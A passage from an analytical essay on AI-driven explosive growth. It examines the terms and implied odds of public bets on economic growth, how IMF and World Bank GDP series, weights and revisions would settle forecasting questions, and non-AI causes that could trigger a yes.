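The bet uses the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) series for seasonally adjusted real GDP per person. It settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. Moll's side wins if no release has shown one by the time the BEA first publishes a figure for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034.

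If a release puts growth over the peak between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties rely on the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. A quarter first estimated at 15.2% therefore fails if the third estimate is 14.8%. But a first estimate of 15.6% wins at once, even if the bureau later cuts it to 14%, because revisions can't reopen a settled bet. Before settlement, revisions can only help the fast growth side. A quarter first reported at 14% could still win if a release two years later put it at 16%, whereas Moll's side has to wait for the deadline however slow growth has been.

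At MacAskill's suggestion, the parties agreed to count only human beings in the population, regardless of who is counted in official statistics. If statisticians counted a billion AI systems alongside 340 million people, output per head would appear to fall by three quarters, even during a boom.

If the bureau abandons the series, or the parties dispute the result for another reason, a neutral arbiter decides. They haven't chosen one, which is probably the weakest part of the terms. By the time they need an arbiter, each side will have a good idea of which candidates would favor it.

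### What the odds imply

Let the fast growth side stake a and its opponents stake b. If the chance of fast growth is p, the bet is fair when the fast growth side's expected winnings equal its expected losses:

p × b = (1 − p) × a

Solving for p gives the implied probability:

p = a/(a + b)

For the 2026 bet, this is 60,000/(60,000 + 240,000), or 20%. It is also 20% for both of Barnett's bets and one sixth, or about 17%, for Karnofsky's.

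The bettors need not believe these numbers. If money is all that matters, MacAskill should accept the bet if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20%, and Moll should accept if he thinks it is below 20%. Moll's own estimate is well below 20%. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. If Moll put the chance of losing at 2%, his original $40,000 stake would have an expected profit of $9,000. He had no reason to offer odds that matched his own belief when someone would accept odds more favorable to him.

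The bet also puts only a loose limit on the probability Karnofsky gave to winning. A reader of Bet On It asked whether his stakes meant that he thought this probability was above one sixth but below one half. The stakes imply only the lower limit, because someone who was 90% sure of winning would gladly risk $1,000 to win $5,000.

People who bet on fast growth need only think that one year of 15% growth has a better than 20% chance, and they may expect much slower growth on average. Smith reads more into the bets by describing these people as forecasting 15% growth and comparing this with the 5.3% that AI experts expected under rapid progress. Those who bet against them may still think explosive growth will come later. Hanson, for example, can consistently bet against 15% growth by 2033 and stand by his tentative projection of far faster growth by 2100.

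The arguments behind a bet can also be about a different event from the one being bet on. Moll and Imas advise readers to think about levels before growth rates. They point out that growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30, which sounds much more extreme than the rate. This is a good check on forecasts of sustained growth, but a single year at 15% makes people only 15% richer. Their other argument applies more directly to a single year. They think double-digit growth requires several things to go right together, including automation across the whole economy, continued spending on what gets automated, and buyers for all the extra output. A one-year boom would still need most of these.

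Large stakes add another complication, because most people dislike risking much of what they own. Someone with $400,000 might stake half of it to win $50,000. If they value money in proportion to its logarithm, a standard assumption in economics, the bet is worthwhile only when the chance of losing is below about 15%. The threshold would be 20% if they valued every dollar equally.

### Money in a rich world or a ruined one

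The formula for implied probability treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever wins, which is doubtful when the bet is about whether everyone becomes rich. If v is the value of a dollar after fast growth, compared with its value without it, the break-even probability becomes:

p = a/(a + v × b)

At four-to-one odds, halving the value of a dollar (v = 0.5) raises the break-even probability from 20% to 33%. If a dollar is worth only a tenth as much, the probability rises to 71%. At that value, someone who gave explosive growth a 50% chance could sensibly refuse the bet, even though 50% is well above the apparent break-even of 20%.

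For the 2026 bet, the distortion depends on whether growth continues after the winning quarter. If growth stopped there and a dollar's value fell in proportion to average income, v would be about 0.87 and the break-even probability about 22%. But people who expected the boom to continue would expect to be far richer anyway, so they would have little use for the payout. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, the hosts raise the same issue as a puzzle about interest rates: if growth of 20% a year were coming, people should be borrowing heavily against their future wealth.

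However, a particular bettor might not share in average growth. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI could find a dollar twice as valuable in a boom, which lowers their break-even probability to 11%. An opponent who owns shares that would soar, and so values a dollar half as much in a boom, should accept the bet at any probability below 33%. The two could agree that the chance of a boom is exactly 20% and both still gain from the bet as insurance, so their betting would not show that they disagree.

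MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity, so their value depends less on his own income than on how much the charity could still do with $40,000 after growth had taken off. That might be very little if the dangerous period had already passed.

Caplan wanted his bet with Barnett to use shares in an S&P 500 fund, which tracks large American companies, because $2,000 would be "a trivial sum in 2043" if Barnett were right. Barnett's bet with Sanders uses a similar fund. The loser pays whatever the original investment is worth when the bet is settled, so the stakes grow with the stock market, especially if AI makes companies much more valuable.

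If the fund, after inflation, quadruples by 2043 in an ordinary world but rises twentyfold in an explosive one, Barnett stands to lose $2,000 in the first case or win $40,000 in the second. If a dollar were equally valuable in both worlds, those stakes would imply a probability below 5%. If a dollar were worth a fifth as much after the explosion, the implied probability would be 20% again. Index funds therefore remove the distortion only if share prices rise about as much as the value of a dollar falls. Share prices might rise less than that, since the gains could go to new private companies, foreign ones or governments.

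The other two bets adjust the stakes for consumer prices. This keeps inflation from reducing what the prize can buy, but the prize would still matter less to a winner who is already rich.

The possibility of a catastrophe distorts the odds in both directions. If one halved world output, $5,000 would matter more than it does now, both to Karnofsky and to Caplan, who would have to pay it. But Karnofsky might never receive the money, because the stakes are void if either man dies or becomes incapacitated, though the bet would still have an official winner. Deaths unrelated to the outcome don't affect the odds, because they cancel wins and losses equally. But if either man died in half of the outcomes in which Karnofsky is right, Karnofsky's break-even probability would rise from 17% to 29%.

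Paying in advance would avoid much of this. The skeptic could give the believer $40,000 now, and the believer would return $50,000, adjusted for inflation and interest, if no boom came. The believer could then spend the money while it was still useful. None of the four bets works this way. In an earlier bet on whether AI could get A grades on Caplan's exams, Barnett, the believer, paid Caplan, the skeptic, in advance. That arrangement protects the skeptic against default but doesn't help a believer who expects money to lose its value. The 2026 bet has no advance payment or escrow, so everyone can keep their money invested until it settles, but each winner has to trust an opponent to pay.

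### An official figure or an opponent's judgment

The 2026 bet relies almost entirely on an official number. Caplan and Karnofsky rejected that approach. In their bet, Caplan himself decides whether the world's real output was "conceptually, as opposed to officially" either four times or half its 2024 level.

Using an official figure prevents either side's bias from affecting the result, and outsiders can check it. But the figure might not reflect the change that the bet is about. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in real GDP growth. Moll would then win the bet, although anyone living through it would probably think that MacAskill had understood AI better.

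Karnofsky's example is an AI that produces huge amounts of material in outer space for its own purposes. National statistics might leave out this output because it belonged to no country and nobody bought it. Caplan has promised to count it, but he would have to decide what it was worth without a market price, and two fair-minded judges could easily give values that differed by a factor of ten.

Cheap goods raise a similar problem. A reader asked whether Karnofsky would win if AI produced far more but prices fell so low that official output hardly rose. Another replied that real output already accounts for falling prices, but that a glut of zucchini beyond what anyone wanted wouldn't count. Excluding unwanted goods conflicts with the promise about outer space, where goods could count even if no human wanted them, though it is a natural way to think about output. The first reader also doubted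 that a price adjustment would work well if manufactured goods became almost free while human services stayed expensive. The terms leave both questions to Caplan.

The wording gives Karnofsky some protection, because Caplan only has to find it "plausible", not likely, that output passed one of the limits in some year. One reader joked that AI might take output to 3.99 times its 2024 level. In that case, the honest ruling would probably be that Karnofsky had won, because no estimate of conceptual output could be precise enough to exclude a multiple of 4.

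Caplan's reputation is the other safeguard. He keeps a public list of his bets, and Metaculus described his winning streak as unbroken for nearly two decades. He is a well-known advocate of betting, so the credibility he would lose by ruling plainly unfairly is worth far more than $5,000. But he might also be reluctant to lose his unbroken record. In the exam bet, Barnett could appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thought the grading unfair. Tabarrok would also be the first person asked to judge the Karnofsky bet, but only if one of the parties dies or becomes incapacitated.

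Barnett's bet with Caplan falls between the two approaches. It sets an exact threshold for world output, but the published terms name neither a data series nor a judge. This omission won't matter if growth stays near 3% or if output doubles in a year. But if one institution reports a 29% rise and another reports 31%, Barnett and Caplan will have to agree on which figure to use when they already know who would win under each.

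## The statistics that settle the questions

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both calculate world output from national figures, but they combine those figures differently and can report different growth rates for the same year. A question that doesn't name a series can therefore have two correct answers.

### From national accounts to real growth

Each country's statistical agency estimates GDP from spending, incomes or the value each industry adds. Most countries broadly follow the 2008 version of an international standard, the System of National Accounts, so their totals are roughly comparable.

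To remove the effect of price changes, the agency has to choose which year's prices to use. The choice usually matters little, but it could matter a lot in an AI boom, because the goods whose output grew fastest would probably also be the ones whose prices fell fastest.

Suppose computing accounts for 20 of an economy's 100 units of output. In one year the volume of computing triples and its price halves, while everything else stays the same. At the old prices, output rises from 100 to 140, or 40%. At the new prices, it rises from 90 to 110, or 22%. A question with a 30% threshold would therefore resolve yes at the old prices and no at the new ones. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, 1.40 and 1.22, which gives growth of 31%.

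Agencies that use chain weighting repeat this kind of calculation every year with up-to-date prices. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists chain weighting for US data since 1980 but none for China, whose base year is 2015. The same computing boom could therefore produce a higher growth rate in China's accounts than in American ones.

### Market rates and purchasing power

National outputs have to be converted into a common unit before they can be added into a world total. Market exchange rates don't account for differences in prices between countries. A dollar converted into rupees at the market rate buys more haircuts in India than a dollar buys in the United States. A purchasing-power rate corrects for this by converting a sum of money into the amount that would buy the same volume of goods and services in the other country. Poorer countries tend to have lower prices, so their output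 looks larger at purchasing-power rates than at market rates.

In a hypothetical world with two economies, prices in the first are half as high as in the second, and the first is growing much faster.

| | Growth | Output at market rates | Output at purchasing-power rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First economy | 25% | 40 → 50 | 80 → 100 |
| Second economy | 3% | 60 → 61.8 | 60 → 61.8 |
| World | | 100 → 111.8 | 140 → 161.8 |
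| World growth | | 11.8% | 15.6% |

With the same national data, growth passes a 15% threshold at purchasing-power rates but misses it at market rates. If the richer economy booms instead, the results reverse, and growth is 16.2% at market rates and 12.4% at purchasing-power rates.

The real gap is smaller, but it has the same cause. For 2025, the IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026), published in April, gives world growth of 3.4% at purchasing-power weights and 2.9% at market-rate weights. China grew by 5.0% and India by 7.6%, compared with 2.1% for the United States and 1.4% for the euro area. At purchasing-power rates, China accounts for 19.6% of world output and the United States for only 14.6%. Emerging and developing economies together have about 61% of the weight on this measure, and the published growth rates imply that they have about 42% at market rates:

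0.39 × 1.9% + 0.61 × 4.4% = 3.4%

0.58 × 1.9% + 0.42 × 4.3% = 2.9%

The World Bank's headline figure for 2025 was also 2.9%, according to The Standard's *World Bank cuts global growth outlook to 25pc* (2026). The World Bank weights it by market exchange rates, so almost all of the half-point gap between the two institutions' best-known figures comes from the difference in weights.

The choice of weights would matter much more in a boom led by rich countries, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects from rapid AI progress. If advanced economies had grown by 30% in 2025 and the rest of the world had grown at its actual rate, world growth would have been 14.5% at purchasing-power weights and about 19% at market-rate weights. Only the market-rate figure would pass the tournament's 15% threshold.

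Purchasing-power weights seem better suited to most of these questions because they come closer to measuring the quantity of goods and services the world produces. But a forecaster who expects AI to transform rich countries first should give a higher probability when the question uses market exchange rates.

### The series a question could name

Five sources cover most or all of the world:

| Source | Economies | First year | Weights | New data |
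|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, World Development Indicators | 217 | 1961 for growth | Market rates of 2015 for the main series | Several times a year |
| IMF, World Economic Outlook | 197 | 1980 | Purchasing power, with a second rate at market weights | April and October |
| United Nations national accounts | Over 200 | 1970 | Market rates | Yearly |
| Penn World Table | 185 | 1950 | Purchasing power | Every few years |
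| Maddison Project | 169 | Year 1, for some regions | Purchasing power | Every few years |

The last two are academic databases for comparing countries over long periods, and each new version can revise the figures for past years as well as add recent ones. The Penn World Table released in October 2025 ends in 2023, and the Maddison Project's 2023 release ends in 2022. They are useful for studying the history behind Roodman's forecast, but they are updated too slowly for a question with a deadline. The United Nations data come out every year and include countries that the IMF leaves out, such as Cuba and North Korea, so they are a reasonable fallback for questions that measure output at market exchange rates.

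According to Our World in Data's *World Development Indicators* (2026), the World Bank calculates its main growth series by converting each country's constant-price output into dollars at a single reference year's exchange rate, then adding up the results. A country's share of the total can grow as it produces more, but later changes in exchange rates have no effect. By July 2026 the series included 2025.

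A forecast that names only the World Bank as its source is ambiguous, because the Bank publishes at least four world growth rates. Its *World Development Indicators* contain the main series and one based on purchasing power. Two more appear in *Global Economic Prospects*, a forecasting report issued each January and June. The report's headline rate uses average prices and market exchange rates for 2010–19 (World Bank, *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022*, 2022). A separate line in the June 2026 growth table uses average purchasing-power weights for the same years (World Bank, 2026).

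The IMF publishes its full database in April and October, with short updates in January and July. Its market-rate figure for world growth weights each country by its average GDP in dollars over the preceding three years, which would understate growth during a fast, uneven boom. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and prices and exchange rates stay constant. One grows by 45% a year for three years and the other by 3%. In the third year their combined output rises by 30.9%, but the IMF's method gives 28.0%, because the average still includes a year from before the boom.

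According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the IMF does not publish a constant-price total for world output in any common currency, which is a problem for any previous-peak rule. Manifold's 30% question names the IMF database as a source for such a total, but the only world totals there include inflation. To apply the rule properly, someone has to start an index at 100 and raise it by each year's real growth rate.

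The IMF database contains forecasts up to five years ahead alongside the historical figures. For world totals, the IMF treats the year of publication as the first forecast year, so a figure for 2034 published in October 2034 is still a forecast, though a reader might mistake it for a result.

Even the historical figures include estimates. The latest actual national accounts data for Venezuela, for example, are from 2018, and IMF staff have estimated the years since. The IMF normally calculates a group total only if it has data for at least 90% of the group's weight. Under this rule, if either the United States or China stopped reporting, the IMF could not calculate a world total unless its staff estimated the missing data. Either country might stop reporting if 30% growth made the world turbulent.

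### The distance to each threshold

The latest IMF figures, from October 2026, put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and a projected 3.1% in 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). The World Bank's main series shows 2.92% for 2025, according to a copy in *Global* (2026), published by the research firm TrendForce. The table compares both 2025 figures with the thresholds in the main forecasting questions.

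| Criterion | Growth needed per year | Percentage points above the IMF's 3.5% | Percentage points above the World Bank's 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average above 6% | 6% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| One year of 15% growth | 15% | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Doubling in four years | 18.9% | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| One year of 30% growth | 30% | 26.5 | 27.1 |

The choice of series currently makes little difference to how far world growth is from 30%, but it matters more for questions about ordinary growth. On Matthew_Barnett's question about world growth in 2030, 36 forecasters gave an estimate of 3.79%. That is 0.3 points above the IMF's figure for 2025, which could be a normal fluctuation, but 0.9 points above the World Bank's, which would be a noticeable acceleration. Without knowing which series the forecasters had in mind, we can't tell whether they expected AI to raise growth.

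### Revisions

Estimates of growth in a given year keep changing after the year ends. These are the successive figures for 2025:

| Release | World Bank headline | IMF headline |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2.3% | |
| October 2025 | | 3.2% |
| January 2026 | 2.7% | |
| April 2026 | | 3.4% |
| June 2026 | 2.9% | |
| October 2026 | | 3.5% |

The January figure and the size of the change since June 2025 come from GDN Online (2026), and the October 2025 projection comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). The releases from 2025 were forecasts made before the year had ended, so the early changes are partly forecasting errors. But the figures for 2025 continued to rise in 2026.

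Suppose a question had asked whether world output would grow by at least 3.5% in 2025, according to the IMF. The answer is no under the April 2026 release and yes under the October release. A question that specified the IMF and the weights but not the release would not have settled which answer counts.

A single country can account for much of a revision to world growth. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the IMF raised its figure for India's 2025 growth by one percentage point. India accounts for 8.2% of world output at purchasing-power weights, so this added about 0.08 points to the IMF's figure for world growth, or roughly two fifths of its rise from 3.2% to 3.4%.

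Revisions of a few tenths of a point would change the answer to a 30% question only if growth came very close to 30%. But revisions could be much larger in a boom, because statisticians would have to measure new companies and products that their surveys didn't yet cover.

### Rebasing

An outdated statistical system can miss a lot of output, as Nigeria's did. Its statisticians recently replaced their 2010 base year with 2019, using new surveys of businesses, farms and households. They added previously unrecorded activities, including the digital economy, parts of the informal economy and small modular oil refineries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* reports that the change raised Nigeria's nominal GDP for 2019 by 40.8%.

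The 40.8% increase in Nigeria's GDP figure came from a statistical revision and did not make Nigerians that much richer. Comparing the new figure for 2019 with the old figure for 2018 would misleadingly show growth far above 30%. The correct comparison uses two years from the same release, and the IMF often links old and new data to avoid artificial jumps.

Nigeria's rebasing raised the level of world output by only about 0.3%, because the country now accounts for 1.1% of the total at purchasing-power rates. It had almost no effect on world growth, since Nigeria's growth rate of 4.0% is close to the world's. The same percentage revision to China's output would raise the world level by about 8%. Anyone who compared figures from different releases would mistake that increase for growth equal to more than half of a 15% threshold.

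Rebasing could also hide an AI boom. If an agency missed a new industry for nine years and then revised the whole period, the added output would appear as slightly faster growth in each year. A 40.8% correction spread evenly over nine years adds only about 3.9% a year. A question about a single year of 30% growth might therefore resolve as no, even though the economy had become much larger.

Purchasing-power weights are also revised. Statisticians compare prices across countries in occasional rounds of the International Comparison Program. The IMF's current weights use the 2021 round, published in May 2024, according to its *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2025). For other years, the IMF adjusts each country's purchasing-power rate by its inflation relative to American inflation. If prices rise by 10% in a country and by 4% in the United States, the country's rate is multiplied by 1.10/1.04,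 a rise of 5.8%. Errors can build up until the next round corrects them.

The corrections can be very large. The 2005 round, published at the end of 2007, cut estimates of China's purchasing-power output by about 40%. At today's growth rates, such a cut would lower world growth by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. But if China grew by 40% in a year and everyone else by 10%, world growth would be 15.9% with China's present weight and 13.8% after the cut. A new price survey could therefore reverse the answer to a question about whether world growth will reach 15%, even if no country changed its own growth figures.

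Base years for world totals change too. The World Bank's main series now uses 2015 dollars, but its *Metadata Glossary* refers to 2010 dollars and an older copy of its definition refers to 2005 dollars. Metaculus still has a question about world GDP in 2028, measured in 2010 dollars, on which 98 forecasters gave a median of $112 trillion. Whoever settles it may have to convert a newer series back into 2010 dollars. Adjusting for American inflation and extending the old series with the new growth rates may give different results, because exchange rates against the dollar also changed between the two base years.

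### How to write the data clause

A question writer can prevent most of these problems in a few sentences:

1. Name the exact series, with its code if it has one. In the IMF database, NGDP_RPCH is world growth at purchasing-power weights and NGDP_RPCHMK is world growth at market-rate weights.
2. State the weights in words as well, in case the institution changes its method or its codes.
3. For a previous-peak rule or a doubling, explain how to calculate the level of output. Multiplying successive growth rates works if they all come from the same release.
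4. Choose the release and exclude forecasts. The October edition of the following year is a reasonable compromise, since it allows time for the first corrections without a long delay. The deadline for settling the question has to fall after that release.
5. Decide what happens to later revisions. The simplest rule is to ignore anything published after the chosen release, but to use that release's revised figures for earlier years. The 2026 bet on American output allows later releases to turn a no into a yes, which favors one side.
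6. Name a fallback with the same kind of weights, and a person to decide if both series disappear. Replacing a purchasing-power series with a market-rate one would change the event that people had forecast.

For a question about 30% growth by 2040, the clause might read:

"This question uses real world growth at purchasing-power weights (NGDP_RPCH) from the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook*. For each year from 2027 to 2040, an index of world output is calculated from the annual growth rates since 1980 in the edition published in October of the following year. The question resolves yes if the index for that year exceeds 130% of its highest earlier value. Forecasts and later revisions are ignored. If the IMF has not published the series by the end of that following year, the question uses the World Bank's constant-price, purchasing-power series as it stands on that date. If neither is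 available, the named judge decides, using the same weights."

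## Events other than AI that could settle a question

A carefully written data clause establishes how much world output grew, but seldom why it grew. Most criteria would count growth from a recovery, a statistical error or another technology, though Cotra's definition would not. Even the tournament survey's definition of transformative AI would have counted a boom caused by fusion power. AI could also transform the world without the question resolving yes. Anyone who wants to turn a growth forecast into a forecast about AI has to correct for both possibilities.

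### Recovery from a disaster

Suppose a disaster cuts world output from a record 100 to 75, and output returns to 98 the next year. Growth in the recovery year is 98/75 − 1, or 30.7%. That meets a criterion of 30% growth over the previous year, even though output is still 2% below its record. The question would stay open under a rule that measures growth from the previous peak.

If output falls by a share d and fully recovers in one year, growth in that year is d/(1 − d). A fall of just over 13% can therefore be followed by a year of 15% growth, and a fall of just over 23% by a year of 30% growth. Rebounds can also meet criteria that cover several years. Suppose output regains its old level within a year and then grows by 3% a year. Measured from the low point, growth averages more than 6% a year over ten years if the fall was just over 27%, and output doubles in four years if the fall was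 just over 45%.

Only some question titles exclude growth that is just a rebound from an earlier fall in output. One Metaculus title refers to output exceeding 130% of "its highest level from any previous year". The title of the question with the 58% forecast refers only to growth of at least 30%, and the title of the question about the century's fastest year doesn't mention a previous peak either.

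World output has not rebounded by close to 30% in the past 80 years. The World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020) counts 14 global recessions since 1870, defined as falls in world output per person. The deepest were in 1914, 1930–32 and 1945–46. Output per person fell by nearly 4% in 2020, the largest fall since 1945–46, and the next year had the largest first-year rebound from any global recession since 1960, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026). That rebound was about 5.5%, from $10,542 to $11,125 per person, according to *Constant GDP per capita for the World* in FRED, the US Federal Reserve's online database. Total output was forecast at the time to grow by 5.6% in 2021, which Arteta, Guénette and colleagues (2021), in *Global Economic Prospects*, called the strongest pace after a recession in 80 years.

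Deeper recessions tend to bring stronger first-year recoveries, so a worse disaster could bring a bigger rebound, though rebuilding after a war takes time. By 1946 output per person in Britain, France and Germany had fallen by a quarter from its pre-war level, according to DeLong (1997), in *Slouching Towards Utopia?*. Regaining that loss in one year would have taken growth of 33%. According to a VoxEU column, bombing had destroyed much of Germany's urban housing, and Allied policy held back the German recovery until 1947. West Germany's boom then doubled living standards in about a decade, or roughly 7% growth a year. A pandemic or a temporary shutdown seems more likely than a war to cause a sharp rebound, because it leaves factories intact.

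A rough estimate of the chance of a false yes at the 15% growth threshold is 2.5%, assuming a 10% chance that a disaster cuts world output by at least 13% before 2100 and a one-in-four chance that output then recovers within a year. For 30% growth, the estimate is 1%, assuming a 4% chance of a fall of at least 23% and the same chance of recovery. For comparison, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that a biological catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a smaller disaster could cut output by 13%.

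A previous-peak rule removes this risk, but it can delay or miss an AI boom that follows a slump. Suppose output falls from 100 to 75 and AI then drives growth of 31% a year. Output reaches 98 in the first year and 129 in the second, only 29% above the old peak, so a question with a 30% threshold resolves as yes only in the third year. If the boom lasts just two years, it never counts. This drawback seems small, since deep slumps just before an AI boom should be rare.

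### Errors in the statistics

A rebasing like Nigeria's could wrongly settle a question about world output as "yes" only if it affected a much larger economy and somebody compared the new figures with the old ones. A change in what counts as output could have a larger effect. If statisticians started counting unpaid housework and childcare, and this added 20% to measured world output, a careless comparison with the previous year's total would pass a 15% growth threshold. Normally they would also recalculate the earlier years, which would prevent this error.

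Leaving out the price adjustment is an easier mistake to make. In current dollars, world output rose from $1.36 trillion in 1960 to $3.00 trillion in 1970, according to the September 2024 release of FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. That is growth of 8.2% a year, which would meet the 6% ten-year criterion without any contribution from AI. Routine revisions are a much smaller problem for old figures. FRED's totals for the 1960s in the October 2025 release differ from those in the September 2024 release by less than 0.4%.

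The adjustment can also fail during very high inflation. If prices rise a hundredfold and statisticians record only an eightyfold rise, unchanged output appears to grow by 25%. In a country with 1% of world output, this error adds 0.25 percentage points to measured world growth. Countries with nearly half of world output would have to make the same error in the same year to lift measured world growth from 3% to 15%. Bad statistics probably have about a 0.5% chance of causing a false yes at the 15% threshold, and a lower chance at the others.

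### Other technologies

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives a 2% chance of explosive growth without advanced AI, partly because of two technologies. Brain emulation would run human minds on computers, so investment could once again increase the number of minds. Radical biotechnology might make people more capable, including at biotechnology. He also allows for causes nobody has thought of. He considers the 2% less stable than his other probabilities and thinks 5–10% could be reasonable.

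The 2% applies only to the 55% of futures in which AI able to replace remote workers doesn't arrive by 2080, so it contributes 1.1 percentage points to his total of about 28%. Raising it to 10% would increase that contribution to only 5.5 points. A single year of fast growth should be somewhat more likely than meeting his strict ten-year criterion.

Brain emulation could also settle questions that do require AI. Cotra's definition, for example, refers to software, and an emulated brain is software. A question writer who wants to exclude emulations should say so in the question.

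Cheap energy is a weaker candidate. One trader on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* thought such growth might come around 2033 if the world went "really crazy" building solar panels. But in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) assume growth of only 1–3% a year even with practically unlimited clean energy. In their scenarios, abundant energy lets the economy become larger without making it grow faster.

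The weak-link formula supports the same conclusion. With σ at 0.3, if energy accounts for a tenth of all costs and becomes free, output rises by less than 5%, or by 16% if everyone who produced energy moves to other work. The 16% rise would pass the tournament's threshold only if it came in a single year, and power plants take longer than that to build.

Advanced manufacturing could have a larger effect. If factories produced a sixth of world output and doubled their production in a year while everything else grew by 3%, world output would grow by about 19%, enough to pass a 15% threshold but not a 30% one. Without AI, though, the factories would still need workers, and the supply of workers can't double in a year.

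### Catch-up by poorer countries

Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that richer ones already have. This could help meet the ten-year criterion but would hardly affect the others. Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* puts average world growth from 1961 to 2024 at 3.46%. A ten-year average above 6% would require growth close to the 1964 record of 6.6% for the whole decade.

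If advanced economies keep growing at their 2025 rate of 1.9%, the rest of the world would have to average about 8% a year for ten years at purchasing-power weights, or 10% at market-rate weights. It grew by about 4.4% in 2025. Davidson notes in the Open Philanthropy report that even China never sustained more than 10% during its catch-up, so nearly every developing country would have to come close to China's best performance at the same time. The chance of this is probably below 2%. World growth of 15% in one year would require the same countries to grow by 23% at purchasing-power weights, and world growth of 30% would require 48%.

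Poorer countries can catch up with rich ones without bringing world output growth near any of these thresholds. Giving the whole world Swiss living standards by 2100 would take about eight times today's output, according to a Fortune (2026) article about a McKinsey book. That is growth of only 2.8% a year.

The table gives rough probabilities of a yes resolution by 2100 without AI. These are judgments based on the evidence above, and accepting Davidson's 10% would add about four percentage points to the technology row.

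| Cause | Ten-year average above 6% | One year of 15% | Doubling in four years | One year of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound, without a previous-peak rule | 1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Faulty statistics | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Another technology | 3% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Catch-up | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Total | 6.2% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Total with a previous-peak rule | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

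Davidson's figures also suggest that AI would be behind most sustained growth at lower rates. He gives about an 8% chance that output per person grows by 5% to 30% a year for more than twenty years. Nearly all of this comes from futures in which AI starts to speed up growth and then meets a bottleneck:

0.45 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.07

The last factor is his 80% chance that growth has already passed 5% when the bottleneck takes effect.

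### Transformative AI without a yes

Hadshar reports that some tournament teams argued that war would slow AI development, and others that it would speed it up by starting an arms race. The teams also mentioned economic downturns and catastrophes unrelated to AI. "No" is the correct answer if one of these events prevents transformative AI from arriving, but it is an error if the AI exists and a disaster stops output growth or the recording of it.

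The longer the period of growth a question measures, the more likely it is that a disaster will prevent it from resolving yes after transformative AI arrives. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 2% each year after the AI arrives, and that statistics take a year to appear. The chance that a disaster prevents a yes is then about 4% for a one-year jump, 10% for a four-year doubling and 20% for a ten-year average.

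If official statistics collapsed, the Manifold question would resolve to no, while the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* would leave the decision to an arbiter. A disaster could leave Barnett's bet with Caplan without a result, because the terms in Bet On It cancel the bet if either man dies before it is settled.

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to settle the question, and this possibility matters most when the growth forecast is low. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, nearly as high as the 2.75% they gave for a 15% jump in world output. If all those catastrophes came from AI that could have caused the jump, and all of them prevented it, the two forecasts would add up to a 4.9% chance of AI that powerful. Some people would survive many such catastrophes, so the true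 adjustment is probably smaller.

### Correcting a probability for both errors

Let Q be the published probability of a yes, N the chance of a yes without AI, and b the share of futures with sufficiently powerful AI in which something prevents a yes. If P is the chance that such AI arrives in time, then:

Q = N + (1 − b) × P

P = (Q − N)/(1 − b)

The next table applies this to a published probability of 20% by 2100, using the estimates above.

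| Criterion | N | b | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average above 6%, no peak rule | 6.2% | 20% | 17% |
| One year of 15%, no peak rule | 5.0% | 4% | 16% |
| One year of 15%, previous-peak rule | 2.5% | 4% | 18% |
| Doubling in four years, no peak rule | 1.9% | 10% | 20% |
| One year of 30%, no peak rule | 2.7% | 4% | 18% |
| One year of 30%, previous-peak rule | 1.7% | 4% | 19% |

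A single year of 30% growth above the previous peak needs the least correction, because both errors are small. The four-year doubling ends up closer to 20%, but only because its two errors happen to cancel, which they wouldn't if the risk of war were higher.

An earlier deadline also reduces N. Metaculus users' forecast for Caplan's bet implies a 15% chance of a 30% jump by 2043. If the 1.7% in the table is spread evenly over the years to 2100, about 0.4% falls before that deadline. The corrected probability is then (15 − 0.4)/0.96, or 15.2%. This correction is far smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast.

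The same calculation can remove almost all of a low forecast. Subtracting 2.5% from the superforecasters' 2.75% leaves about 0.3% for AI, which is hard to reconcile with their 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They probably gave other causes much less than 2.5%, or didn't consider them. N should therefore be the forecaster's own estimate wherever one exists, and it can't exceed Q.

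## How the forecasts were revised between 2020 and 2026

Someone who revises a forecast of very fast growth may have changed their mind about when capable AI will arrive, or about how it would affect output. Since 2020 many forecasters have brought forward their dates for capable AI, but it is much less clear whether they have changed their minds about the growth that would follow. Checking this requires at least two answers from the same person or panel, or to the same question, and few such pairs exist. Some forecasters also changed the event they were forecasting.

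### Cotra's date and her target

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She measured the size of that change by comparing the odds:

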